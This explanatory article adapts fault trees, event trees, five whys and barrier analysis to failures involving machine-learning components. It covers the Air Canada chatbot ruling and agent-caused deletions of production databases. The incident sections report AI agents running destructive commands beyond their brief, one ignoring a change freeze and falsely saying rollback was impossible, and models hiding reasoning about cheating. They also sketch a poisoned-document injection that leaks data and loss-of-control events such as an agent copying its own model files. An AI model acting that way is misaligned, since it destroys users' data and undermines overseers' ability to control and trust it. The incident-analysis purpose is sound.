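# Fault trees, five whys and barrier analysis for failures involving machine learning components

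## How the classical tools work and what they assume

Causal analysis, or root cause analysis, is the part of an investigation in which people work out why something went wrong so that they can stop it from happening again. Engineers and accident investigators share a set of tools for this, nearly all of them diagrams or tables that fit on a sheet of paper. The tools came from work on missiles, nuclear plants, oil platforms and car factories, and hospitals later adopted some of them. Engineers also use several of the tools to predict how a design could fail.

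The people who devised these tools had in mind machines whose parts wear out at measurable rates, or whose logic is written down where others can read it. Many machines now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The usual kind is a neural network, a program that turns an input such as an image into an output using a very large set of numbers. An automatic training procedure adjusts these numbers until most outputs are correct. How well the old tools work on such a machine depends on what each one assumes.

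Suppose a car has a camera and a neural network (the detector) that checks every image for pedestrians. When the detector reports one in the car's path, the car's computer signals the brake actuator, the device that applies the brakes. The driver should also be watching the road. At dusk, a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Neither the car nor the driver brakes, and the car hits the pedestrian.

### Fishbone diagrams and five whys

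A fishbone diagram needs little more than a problem and a few people who know the system. They write the problem at one end of a long line, the head of the fish, draw ribs for broad categories of cause, and write particular causes on each rib. Kaoru Ishikawa, a Japanese specialist in quality control, made the diagram popular, and it is often called an Ishikawa diagram. For the car, an equipment rib might hold the detector, the camera and the actuator, a people rib the driver and the engineers who approved the detector, and a surroundings rib the fading light. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a standard for investigations at the department's own sites, describes the diagram as a way to categorise potential causes. The diagram does not show which of those causes were at work that evening.

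Five whys follows a single line of cause instead. The investigator writes down the problem, asks why it happened, asks why of the answer, and keeps going. Five is a rule of thumb. For the car, the chain might run like this:

> The car hit a pedestrian. Why? It did not brake. Why? The detector reported no pedestrian. Why? Its training images included few people at dusk. Why? The team had collected most of its images by day. Why? Nobody had set a target for lighting conditions.

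A team using five whys treats the last answer as the root cause and applies the remedy there. A second team could start from "the driver did not brake" and never mention the detector.

Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, traces the method to Toyota's production system and to Taiichi Ohno, who treated it as the basis of the company's scientific approach. Card thinks accident investigators should abandon it, and illustrates why with a case in which a patient receives another patient's medicine. One chain of causes runs from an unchecked wristband back through a missing wristband and a broken printer to a label jam and the printer's poor design. An equally defensible chain runs from two patients with similar names in one room, through a norovirus outbreak among the nurses, to a workplace culture of just getting the job done. Card's full diagram of the error has 30 causal pathways and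 more than 75 causes and contributing factors, but a single chain identifies only one cause to fix. The most distant cause is also not always the best one to fix, since the printer's design would hardly matter if nurses could not give a drug without checking the wristband.

Organisations that teach five whys have reservations about it too. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) offers it for "a very superficial review" and rules it out as a key technique for patient-safety investigations in complex systems. The U.S. Department of Energy accepts it for a quick look at apparent causes but does not prefer it for finding root causes.

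### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a top event, the unwanted event the analyst wants to explain, and works down to basic events, the causes the analyst does not break down further. Ericson (1999) credits the technique to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs, who developed it around 1961 for the US Air Force to evaluate the Minuteman missile's launch control system. Boeing, which later applied it to the whole missile, dates the idea to 1962. According to NASA's manual on the method, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely et al., 2002), Minuteman needed only three trees: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for accidental ignition of the motor and one for a faulty launch. NASA itself turned away from quantitative risk analysis after an early calculation gave the Apollo programme an unacceptably low chance of success, and returned to it only after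 the Challenger accident in 1986. According to *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg et al., 2023), the US aviation and nuclear regulators now require fault trees.

Stamatelatos and colleagues divide fault tree analysis into eight steps. The analyst sets the objective, the top event, the scope, the level of detail and the ground rules, then constructs the tree, evaluates it and interprets the result. The main rule for constructing the tree is to "think small". Under each event, the analyst writes only its immediate, necessary and sufficient causes, then treats each of those in the same way. If no water comes out of a tap, for example, the immediate causes are that something is blocking the tap or that no water is reaching it. More remote causes, such as a failure at the water company, come several steps later. An AND gate joins the causes to the event above them if all of them must occur,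 and an OR gate joins them if one is enough.

For the car, the tree looks like this:

- **Top event: the car hits a pedestrian who is in its path.** AND gate:
  - The driver does not brake (basic event D).
  - Automatic braking fails. OR gate:
    - The detector misses the pedestrian (basic event M).
    - The brake actuator fails (basic event A).

A real tree would also include the camera, the computer and the tyres, or a note that the analyst assumes they work. It would still cover only this top event, so analysing a different failure, such as the car braking hard for a shadow, would require another tree.

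The drawing has an exact equivalent in logic. Write T for the top event, a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR:

T = D · (M + A) = D · M + D · A

The right-hand side lists the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any event would make it insufficient. The car has two minimal cut sets, {D, M} and {D, A}. All three events together also cause the collision, but that set is not minimal, because either M or A could be removed. Nicoletti and colleagues define cut sets equivalently by giving each basic event the value 1 if it has occurred and 0 if it has not, then finding the combinations for which the formula equals 1. Three of the eight possible combinations end in a collision. Even without numbers, the list shows that no single failure causes the accident, since each set has two members, and that the driver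 appears in both sets.

Now suppose that, each time a pedestrian is in the car's path, the detector misses with probability 0.01, the actuator fails with probability 0.00001 and the driver does not brake with probability 0.1. If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies within each minimal cut set and adds the results:

- P(D and M) = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- P(D and A) = 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001
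- P(T) ≈ 0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.001001

That is about one collision in a thousand such encounters. Adding the sets' probabilities counts twice the case in which everything fails, and the exact figure is 0.00100099. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the simple sum accurate when most basic events have probabilities below 0.1.

For hardware, the analyst usually starts from a failure rate λ, the expected number of failures per unit of time, and calculates the probability of a failure within time t as P = 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. In NASA's data for the Space Shuttle, an external leak in one kind of burst disk has a rate of 0.0000255 per hour, which gives a probability of about 0.0055 over 217.5 hours. Other events have a probability per demand instead. For a relief valve, this is the probability that it fails to open when the pressure requires it to, and the figure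 does not depend on hours of service. The driver's 0.1 and the detector's 0.01 are also probabilities per demand. The detector's figure is a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a component gives a wrong response to one input drawn from its conditions of use.

The analyst can use these numbers to rank the causes. The set {D, M} accounts for 99.9 per cent of the total probability. An actuator ten times as reliable would barely change that total, while a detector that missed half as often would reduce it to about 0.0005. In the experience of Stamatelatos and colleagues, often only 10 to 20 per cent of the basic events in a tree contribute significantly to the probability of the top event.

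### Event trees

An event tree works forward from one event, branching at each later step that could succeed or fail. Event trees became well known through the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the risks of accidents at nuclear power plants.

Here the starting event is a pedestrian stepping into the car's path. At the first branch, the detector either reports the pedestrian (0.99) or misses them (0.01). If it reports the pedestrian, the actuator either works (0.99999), and the car stops, or fails (0.00001). If automatic braking fails at either point, the driver either brakes (0.9) or does not (0.1). Two of the five paths end in a collision. Their probabilities are 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and 0.99 × 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.00000099, which add up to 0.00100099, the same as the exact figure from the fault tree.

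The probability on each branch is conditional on the branches before it. The 0.1 at the end of the first collision path is the chance that the driver does not brake *given that the detector has missed*, which may differ from the driver's average chance of not braking. The analyst can also extend the event tree past the collision to include whether help arrives in time, which a fault tree for the collision leaves out. Large risk studies combine event trees for the accident sequences with a fault tree for each system that might fail along the way. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that such a study of the Space Shuttle can include tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

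### Causal-factor charts, barrier analysis and bow-tie diagrams

A causal-factor chart is a timeline of an accident that links each event to its contributing conditions. The *Root Cause Analysis Handbook* (2005) attributes it to Ludwig Benner and colleagues at the US National Transportation Safety Board. *Event and Causal Factors Charts* places it within MORT, a broader approach to system safety that W. G. Johnson developed for the Atomic Energy Commission in the early 1970s.

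In the U.S. Department of Energy's version, rectangles hold the events, with dates and times, in order from left to right. Ovals above them hold conditions, and a diamond marks the accident. A dashed outline marks anything the investigators assume but have not confirmed. They start the chart as soon as they learn of the incident and redraw it as evidence comes in. For the car, one rectangle would read "pedestrian steps off kerb" and the next "detector processes images and reports no pedestrian", with an oval for dusk above it. The second rectangle keeps its dashed outline until somebody has read the car's log. The chart is useful largely because it shows which evidence is still missing.

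Barrier analysis starts from a hazard and a target, the person or thing that the hazard can harm. This pairing dates from the 1960s, when James Gibson and William Haddon described injury as an unwanted transfer of energy to the body. A barrier is a measure that can by itself stop a threat from causing the top event, or limit the consequences afterwards, though which safeguards count as barriers is debatable. The investigator fills in a table recording what the barriers were, how each performed, why it failed and how that affected the incident.

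In the U.S. Department of Energy's worked example, a worker with a jackhammer struck a 13.2-kilovolt cable. The drawings were preliminary and did not show the cable. Nobody had obtained an indoor excavation permit, because the planner and the pipefitters did not know they needed one. The worker had no protection from the shock, because the job came with no required hazard controls. For the car, the hazard is the moving vehicle and the target is the pedestrian. Automatic braking did not act because the detector missed the pedestrian, and the driver did not act because, say, the driver was looking at the dashboard screen. "The detector missed the pedestrian" explains much less than "nobody had obtained a permit", because it gives the immediate cause but not the reason for the miss.

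A bow-tie diagram shows the causes and consequences of a top event in one picture, with the top event in the center. Threats are on the left, and a line runs from each one through preventive barriers to the top event. On the right, lines run from the top event through recovery measures to the consequences. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram*, the technique began in the oil and gas industry, and the left half is usually a fault tree and the right half an event tree. The ministry's example is a fire or explosion in a ship's magazine. The threats include ignition sources and heat build-up, the barriers include fire detection, and the measures that limit the damage include blast plates and fire parties.

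The car's bow-tie would have the collision in the middle and its causes, a pedestrian crossing at dusk and a worn actuator, on the left. Automatic braking and the driver would go between the causes and the collision. An energy-absorbing bonnet and an automatic emergency call would go on the right, between the collision and injury or death. Bow-ties are popular largely because non-specialists can follow them. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that a bow-tie gives no probabilities unless someone links it to a fault tree or an event tree, has no standard form, and offers no way to judge whether the chosen safeguards are sufficient.

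### Predicting a failure and explaining one

Fault tree analysis reasons backward from an event to its possible causes, but the event need not have occurred. The Minuteman analysts, for example, reasoned backward from launches that had never happened. Stamatelatos and colleagues compare the method to Sherlock Holmes reasoning back from the evidence to the crime, a comparison that can mislead because Holmes investigates crimes that have already taken place.

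Before a failure, an analyst wants to know every realistic route to the top event and roughly how probable each one is. After a failure, the probability of the top event matters little, and the analyst uses the tree as a list of candidate explanations for how it happened. On the figures above, the detector is about a thousand times more likely than the actuator to have failed, so an investigator can reasonably check it first. But evidence about this particular car outweighs those probabilities. If the log shows that the car's computer never signalled the actuator, and the actuator passes inspection, the investigator can rule out {D, A}, which leaves {D, M}.

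A fault tree from the design stage also needs revising after an accident. It contains only the faults the analysts judged realistic at the time, and the ground rules that Stamatelatos and colleagues report from past analyses generally exclude wiring faults and conditions beyond the design limits. Leaving these out keeps a predictive analysis manageable, but an investigator has to add them back because one of them may have caused the accident.

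| Tool | Use before a failure | Use after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fishbone diagram | Collects ways in which a design might go wrong | Sorts the suspects so that a team can divide up the checking |
| Five whys | Little, since it needs a problem to start from | Follows one line of cause quickly |
| Fault tree | Finds the combinations that would cause the top event and estimates its probability | Lists the possible explanations, which evidence then eliminates |
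| Event tree | Lists the outcomes that could follow a starting event | Marks the path taken and the steps at which a success would have changed the outcome |
| Causal-factor chart | Little, since it needs a sequence of actual events | Holds the evidence in order of time and exposes gaps |
| Barrier analysis | Checks which barriers stand between a hazard and a target | Records how each barrier performed and why |
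| Bow-tie diagram | Displays the planned barriers on both sides of the top event | Supplies a list of barriers to examine |

### The assumptions, and what a neural network does to them

**Parts either work or fail.** Fault trees and event trees require this assumption, and barrier analysis relies on it. Even a valve that opens halfway fits it poorly. A typical detector scores each candidate figure in an image, and an engineer chooses the threshold that turns the score into a yes or a no. A pedestrian who scores 0.48 is missed at a threshold of 0.5 but detected at 0.4. Timing also matters, because a correct detection that comes half a second too late does not stop the car in time. An analyst can define "the detector misses" as a yes-or-no event only after fixing a threshold and a deadline.

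**Failures have stable rates.** The usual calculation for hardware assumes a constant failure rate. It relies on early testing having removed defective parts, the surviving parts not aging, and the remaining failures being random. This may be roughly true of the actuator. A trained network that nobody updates does not wear out. It is also deterministic, so if the detector missed the pedestrian in a certain image, it will miss the pedestrian in that image every time it runs on the same software and hardware. (Some generative models choose among possible outputs at random, but a detector like this one does not.) A mechanic can fix a broken actuator by replacing it with another of the same model, but replacing the network with a fresh copy does not help because the copy has the same fault.

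So the figure of 0.01 depends on both the network and the mix of images that reach it. The chance of a collision may be 0.001 over all encounters, but it is 0.1 for a pedestrian whom this detector always misses, because only the driver can then prevent it.

Published work differs on how much this matters. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) presents a fault tree for an emergency braking system whose detector it describes as deterministic and systematic. It still treats each miss as a random failure with a constant probability, reasoning that the images are a random draw from the possible inputs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that software safety can't feasibly be measured the way hardware safety is, from random breakdowns, and that trying to do so does not help uncover the design flaws that cause systematic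 failures. An analyst who accepts the first paper's approach still has to justify the specific probability used.

**The analyst can break the system's logic into parts.** An analyst draws gates from schematics and from knowledge of what each part does, and Stamatelatos and colleagues hold that a tree succeeds only if the analyst has "a clear and complete understanding of the system". The car as a whole meets this condition well enough to justify the gates above the detector. But an engineer can print out every number in the detector's network and still have no diagram of parts with separate jobs, such as one for legs and another for poor light, from which to draw an AND or an OR. The branch therefore stops at M. Stopping early is normal practice, and analysts usually treat a valve as one event even though it can have more than a hundred parts, but they could break the valve down further if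 they had a reason to.

**Fault trees treat basic events as independent unless the analyst models the link between them.** The multiplication 0.1 × 0.01 relied on this assumption. Dusk makes a pedestrian harder for both the camera and the driver to see. If the driver failed to brake in half of the cases that the detector missed, the collision probability would be about 0.005, five times the earlier result.

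**Causes form a chain that someone can follow back.** Five whys depends entirely on this assumption, and causal-factor charts largely do. In Card's hospital, somebody could open the printer and find the label jam. In the chain for the car, neither the log nor the network contains a record of the link between "the detector reported no pedestrian" and "its training images included few people at dusk". The investigator has inferred that link, perhaps correctly, from a general idea of how training works.

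Determinism does help the investigator. The U.S. Department of Energy recommends change analysis, which compares the failed case with similar cases that went well, for puzzles such as a system that worked 99 times and failed on the hundredth. If nobody has altered the network or the equipment that runs it, the difference must lie in the images it received. An investigator who has the recorded images can run them through the same network to reproduce the miss as often as necessary, then brighten them step by step to test whether the light caused the miss.

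## Choosing the top event when a generative model causes harm

In the car example, the top event needed no discussion, because a collision has a time, a place and a victim. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend analysing failures rather than successes partly because people agree on failures more easily. For example, they may dispute whether a new aircraft is a success, but not whether it has crashed. A generative model produces text, images or other content in response to a request (the prompt). When one causes harm, investigators often have to agree on what the failure was before they can look for its causes, because failures in generated text are seldom as clear as a crash.

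A text generator usually has no specification, like a pump's rated flow, that settles which replies are wrong. A reviewer can compare a reply about refunds with the refund policy, but has nothing similar for a reply that encourages a bad plan. A reply can also cause harm by doing its task well. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) distinguish incompetence-based hazards, in which a system fails at something people want, from competence-based hazards, in which it succeeds at something people do not want. They expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms, and think standard measures such as accuracy are less likely to reveal them.

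Many generative models also choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets the temperature to 1.0 to get varied estimates from a language model. Because outputs vary, an investigator's failure to reproduce one is weak evidence that it never occurred. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in 100 attempts, somebody who repeats it 20 times has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no harmful reply. If 10,000 customers sent the same prompt, about 100 would get a harmful reply.

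Finally, the harm depends on what a person does next. A false refund deadline costs nothing to a customer who keeps the goods.

### Four candidates

A vague top event makes a tree too large and the analysis unfocused, according to PTC's *Fault Tree System Definition*, a manual for fault tree software. An investigator can choose from at least four events that are more specific.

| Top event | What the tree covers | What it leaves out | Who tends to look responsible |
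|---|---|---|---|
| The model produces the output | Training data, prompt, documents supplied with it, temperature, model version | Filters, the product around the model, the user | The model's developer |
| The output reaches a user | All of that, plus filters, human review and the decision to use a model for the task | Whether anyone believed the output | The organisation running the service |
| The user relies on it | All of that, plus warnings, page layout and what else the user knew | Whether relying on it cost anything | The user, for not checking |
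| The loss occurs | All of that, plus later decisions by other people and chances to undo the harm | Bad outputs that happened to cost nothing | Everybody a little, or whoever refused to put it right |

Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, and the model writes a false refund deadline in 1,000 of them. A filter stops 500. The other 500 reach customers, of whom 100 act on the deadline and 25 lose money. The shop could correctly report 1,000, 500, 100 or 25 failures, depending on which event it counts.

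The tree for the loss contains the other three events as branches, which makes it the fullest account of a single case. It works poorly for monitoring because 475 of the false deadlines that customers saw caused no loss, so the shop would learn nothing from them. The model's output is the easiest event to test and the only one of the four that includes the 500 replies the filter stopped. But a team that starts there may never ask why the shop let a model answer questions about refunds. A team that puts the user's reliance at the top may quickly conclude that the customer should have checked, and settle for a disclaimer, which is a weak remedy.

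### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website that day about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out requests made after travel.

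Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an agent said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Neither side produced evidence that the agent explained when to apply. Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto that day for $794.98 and a return flight on 16 November for $845.38, then applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Moffatt was still asking for a partial refund in February, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

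The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it caused a loss. In a fault tree, these five conditions would sit under an AND gate with the loss at the top.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The decision's own fare figures give damages of $670.88, because two of its sums are $10 out.)

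An investigator who puts the displayed message at the top might draw this tree:

- **Top event: on 11 November 2022, the chatbot displays a message that customers can apply for the bereavement fare after travelling.** AND gate:
  - The chatbot produces the message. OR gate:
    - Its stored text was wrong from the start.
    - The policy changed and nobody updated the text.
    - It selects a text meant for another question.
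    - It generates a new, false sentence.
  - No check compares the message with the policy.

The remedies here are to correct the text, feed the chatbot and the web page from one source, and test the replies whenever the policy changes. With the loss at the top, the tree grows:

- **Top event: Moffatt pays $650.88 more than the bereavement fares and does not get it back.** AND gate:
  - The chatbot displays the message (the whole of the first tree).
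  - Moffatt does not learn the real rule from the linked page.
  - The telephone agent does not mention the rule (an assumption, on this evidence).
  - Moffatt buys both tickets at the full fare.
  - Air Canada refuses the refund.

Some remedies now do not require changing the chatbot. Agents who quote a bereavement fare could explain when to apply for it, and the booking page could ask about bereavement before taking payment. Air Canada could also have prevented the loss by honouring the chatbot's message.

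The decision does not establish which branch of the first tree applied, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. *A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, raises the possibility of a rule-based program that matched keywords to scripted replies. An airline spokesperson, quoted in National Magazine, said the chatbot was developed before generative AI was available, which would rule out the last branch under the OR gate. This much-cited "AI chatbot" case therefore probably involved no generative model, though the second tree would look the same if it had.

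### Tests for a usable top event

A top event is ready for use if it passes five tests:

1. **Somebody can observe it in the logs.** "The chatbot displayed this message" passes. "The chatbot misled the customer" needs evidence from elsewhere. In Moffatt's case, the evidence of the message was the customer's own screenshot.
2. **It has a date.** The date fixes which version of the model was running, under which instructions, and which policy was in force.
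3. **It is tied to a loss, actual or possible.** A false fare rule can cost a customer money, but an odd greeting cannot.
4. **It has a stated threshold.** Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this with a drive to work. The driver wants to arrive at 8:30 and can accept 9:00, and the possible outcomes run from a lost hubcap to a fatal crash. The analyst has to choose the point at which failure begins. For a chatbot, it might be any stated deadline that differs from the policy by a day or more.
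5. **It presumes no cause.**

"The model hallucinated" fails the last test because it already contains an explanation, which is that a generative model made up a fluent but false statement. GZERO Media's *keeping your promises* moves directly from the Air Canada ruling to the hallucinations of generative models. An investigator who did the same would examine the model's training and might never ask who last edited the script. The phrase can mislead even when the model is generative, because a model that accurately repeats an out-of-date page also gives customers a false rule, and the remedy is to update the page.

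The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Air Canada* page has a better title because it links inaccurate fare information to a customer's overpayment without giving a cause for the inaccuracy. The entry's date, 11 November 2022, matches the message and the first ticket purchase but not the whole loss, since Moffatt bought the second ticket five days later.

### When the event is a rate

Sometimes harm builds up across many outputs, none of which stands out. An update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 made the model flatter users much more often. One flattering reply is unremarkable, but a change like this can do harm across a very large number of conversations. Wisakanto and colleagues call this build-up of small harms accrual. In their example, biases in automated diagnoses add up until one group of patients is systematically worse off.

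The top event then has to be a failure rate above a set threshold. The team should decide in advance on the threshold, the period, which conversations count, and what reviewers should mark as a failure. For a chatbot that sometimes agrees with customers' factual mistakes, the rate should be the share of conversations containing such a mistake in which the chatbot agrees with it. If the team divided by all conversations, a week with few customer mistakes would look like an improvement in the chatbot.

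Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 such conversations from the week after an update and find that the chatbot agreed with the mistake in 90, or 9 per cent. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000) = 0.018, so the true rate probably lies between 7.2 and 10.8 per cent. If the team had set its threshold at 6 per cent, the top event has occurred. If 9 per cent of a sample of only 100 had shown the problem, the range would be roughly 3 to 15 per cent, and the team could not tell whether the true rate was above the threshold.

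The branches of this tree have to explain a proportion. The updated model may agree more readily, customers may be making different mistakes, or reviewers may have become stricter. To find out whether the model agrees more readily, the team can run the same old prompts through both versions several times and have reviewers mark the replies without knowing which version produced them.

### Events in risk assessments for advanced AI

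Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe each possible accident sequence is, as in the Space Shuttle studies. Researchers have begun to adapt it to predict harm from advanced AI, but an investigator can also use their definitions after harm has occurred.

Wisakanto and colleagues analyze pathways from a feature of the AI system to harm in the world. One of their examples is a system that looks up documents before answering. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, the system stores it, and a later query retrieves it. The system then forwards sensitive data to an outsider, and the harm is a breach of confidentiality. The assessor rates the outcome's severity on six levels and its likelihood on nine, within a stated time frame. After a real breach, "the system forwards sensitive data to an outsider" would be a good top event, because it should appear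 in the logs and can be described without assuming that anyone planted a document.

Murray and colleagues define risk as how often a sequence of events begins each year, times the probability that it runs to completion, times the resulting harm. In one ransomware scenario, criminals break into a smaller company, steal its files, encrypt them and demand payment. The researchers' best guess is that criminals without AI help have a 50 per cent chance of getting malicious code to run, then a 70 per cent chance of gaining administrator rights, and then a 90 per cent chance of collecting the files. All three steps succeed about 32 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9). The researchers ask experts how access to a language model would change such figures. After an actual attack, an investigator can use the steps as a list of places where a model may have helped.

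*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) asks for scenarios that name the initial hazard, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where barriers could fail, and the final harm. Its brief fault tree example has a much looser top event, an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that "successfully destabilizes a democratic election". The listed causes are convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight OR targeting of persuadable voters OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. Read in the usual order, with AND before OR, this would make amplification alone enough to destabilise an election. Regrouping the terms does not help much, because there is no threshold for deciding when an ugly election counts as destabilised.

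### Broad events such as loss of control

Touzet and colleagues also sketch a bow-tie around the event "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent", where an agent is a model that takes actions as well as producing text. Wisakanto and colleagues make the best argument for studying events this broad. An assessor with limited time can examine a few threats in depth or many in outline, and they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Narrow studies can miss harms that arise from combinations of capabilities, and it is unwise to wait for examples when the first one could be catastrophic.

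The objection is that nobody can break such an event down or count it. Murray and colleagues found that their scenarios needed a lot of detail to be estimated credibly, so they gave up some breadth. They think their method should extend to loss of control, though they have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks and acknowledge that loss of control has no AI-free baseline for comparison. They don't claim that it extends to bias or labour market effects. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid false precision by using wide bands instead of exact probabilities, but an assessor can assign a band to an event without being able to recognise it if it happened.

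A top event can be broad, as long as people can tell whether it has happened. The Minuteman analysts covered a whole missile with three top events. "Accidental ignition of the motor" has many possible causes, but everyone would know whether it had occurred. "Loses effective control" needs to be restated as something equally observable, such as "the agent carries out further actions more than 60 seconds after an operator orders it to stop" or "the agent copies its own model files to a computer its operator does not control". Engineers can log and count both events, and draw a tree for each.

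Such a list will never be complete. It would miss, for example, a company that could stop its agents but depends on them too heavily to do so. Analysts predicting failures therefore have good reason to keep the broad event as a heading, with a branch for whatever the list omits. After an incident, investigators know at least some of what the agent did and can put that at the top of the tree.

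## Reconstructing an AI agent's failure step by step

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a text containing its instructions and everything that has happened so far. It then writes either a message or a tool call, which is a request to, for example, run a command or open a web page. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again. Some agents repeat this loop thousands of times, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

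If the scaffold saves every pass, an investigator can read the whole sequence but may still struggle to tell which step caused the failure. A conventional program often halts with an error at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. The damage may then appear many steps after the mistake.

### From the log to the chart

A causal-factor chart shows events in rectangles and conditions in ovals. An agent's log can supply most of the events, but the conditions, such as the permissions the agent had at the time, have to come from records that are easier to lose.

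| Record | What it adds to the chart |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | What people asked for, and which rules the model had in front of it |
| Retrieved pages, files and tool results | Whether the agent misread good information or relied on bad information |
| Tool calls, with exact arguments and times | The events themselves |
| Permissions, passwords and access tokens | What the agent was able to do, whether or not anybody intended it |
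| Versions of the model and scaffold, temperature and other sampling settings | The conditions for running the same step again |
| Reasoning that the model wrote before a call | A possible but unconfirmed explanation of the call, in a dashed outline |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include the training data, the system prompt and the scaffold. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. System and contextual factors belong in the ovals. A cognitive error, such as "the agent misunderstood the request", is an interpretation of one of the rectangles, and the rest of the chart must support it.

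One of their examples shows why the log should hold the text exactly as the model received it. A programming agent fails to fix a bug because the scaffold did not pass on all the error messages from the terminal. An investigator who looks only at the terminal's output would conclude that the agent had ignored those messages.

### What an agent writes about its own reasons

After an accident, people tend to ask the agent why it did what it did. The model generates a fluent answer from the text in its context, as it does for any other reply. That text includes earlier messages and tool calls, but no record of the computation that produced them. The answer is therefore a new explanation that fits the log, and asking again may produce a different one.

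On 24 April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published the command and the agent's later explanation in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The command contains the identifier of the deleted storage volume and the address at the hosting company, Railway, that received the request. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not read Railway's documentation, and had broken its rules.

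Crane treats this as a confession. No log could confirm the guess, but an investigator could use a full log to establish the useful parts without asking the agent: whether anyone had asked for a deletion, whether the agent had opened the documentation, and which rules were in its prompt.

People's statements also need checking. About a day after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab later reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the backups had only looked unavailable and that the company had recovered all the data.

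In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's community for software businesses, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying later that it had "panicked instead of thinking", an explanation that no log entry could confirm or refute. The agent also told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version. Lemkin then reported that the rollback had worked, in a post reproduced by LatestLY. SaaStr calls the agent's false statement a lie, but adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks. This lack of access is enough to explain the wrong answer without any intention to deceive.

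Reasoning that the model wrote *before* acting is better evidence, because the model produced the action from text that included it. It can still be incomplete. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, in its own evaluations of its model Astra, had found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

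### Charting the DataTalks.Club deletion

A deletion in February 2026 has a fuller published timeline than the Replit case. Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted the systems behind DataTalks.Club, which runs data engineering courses. Those systems held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards.

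The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file. The command `terraform apply` creates anything the plan requires that isn't in the state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file.

| Time | Event | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 February | Grigorev adds a new website to the Terraform setup that already runs the course platform | This saves perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code had recommended a separate setup |
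| 26 February, about 10 pm | The agent runs `terraform apply`, which begins creating everything from scratch | The state file is on Grigorev's old computer |
| | Grigorev notices the long list of new resources and cancels | Some duplicates already exist |
| | The agent starts deleting the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool | Grigorev has asked it to delete only those |
| | Grigorev copies the old Terraform folder across and points the agent to it, for comparison | The folder contains the old state file |
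| *Unconfirmed: exact time* | The agent unpacks the folder and replaces the current state file with the old one | Grigorev does not notice |
| | The agent writes that it cannot continue this way and will use `terraform destroy` | Grigorev finds this logical and does not stop it |
| About 11 pm | `terraform destroy` deletes the database, the network and the servers | Automatic approval, no deletion protection, and backups that disappear with the database |
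| 27 February, about 12:30 am | Amazon's support staff find a backup that Grigorev cannot see | Grigorev has paid for faster support |
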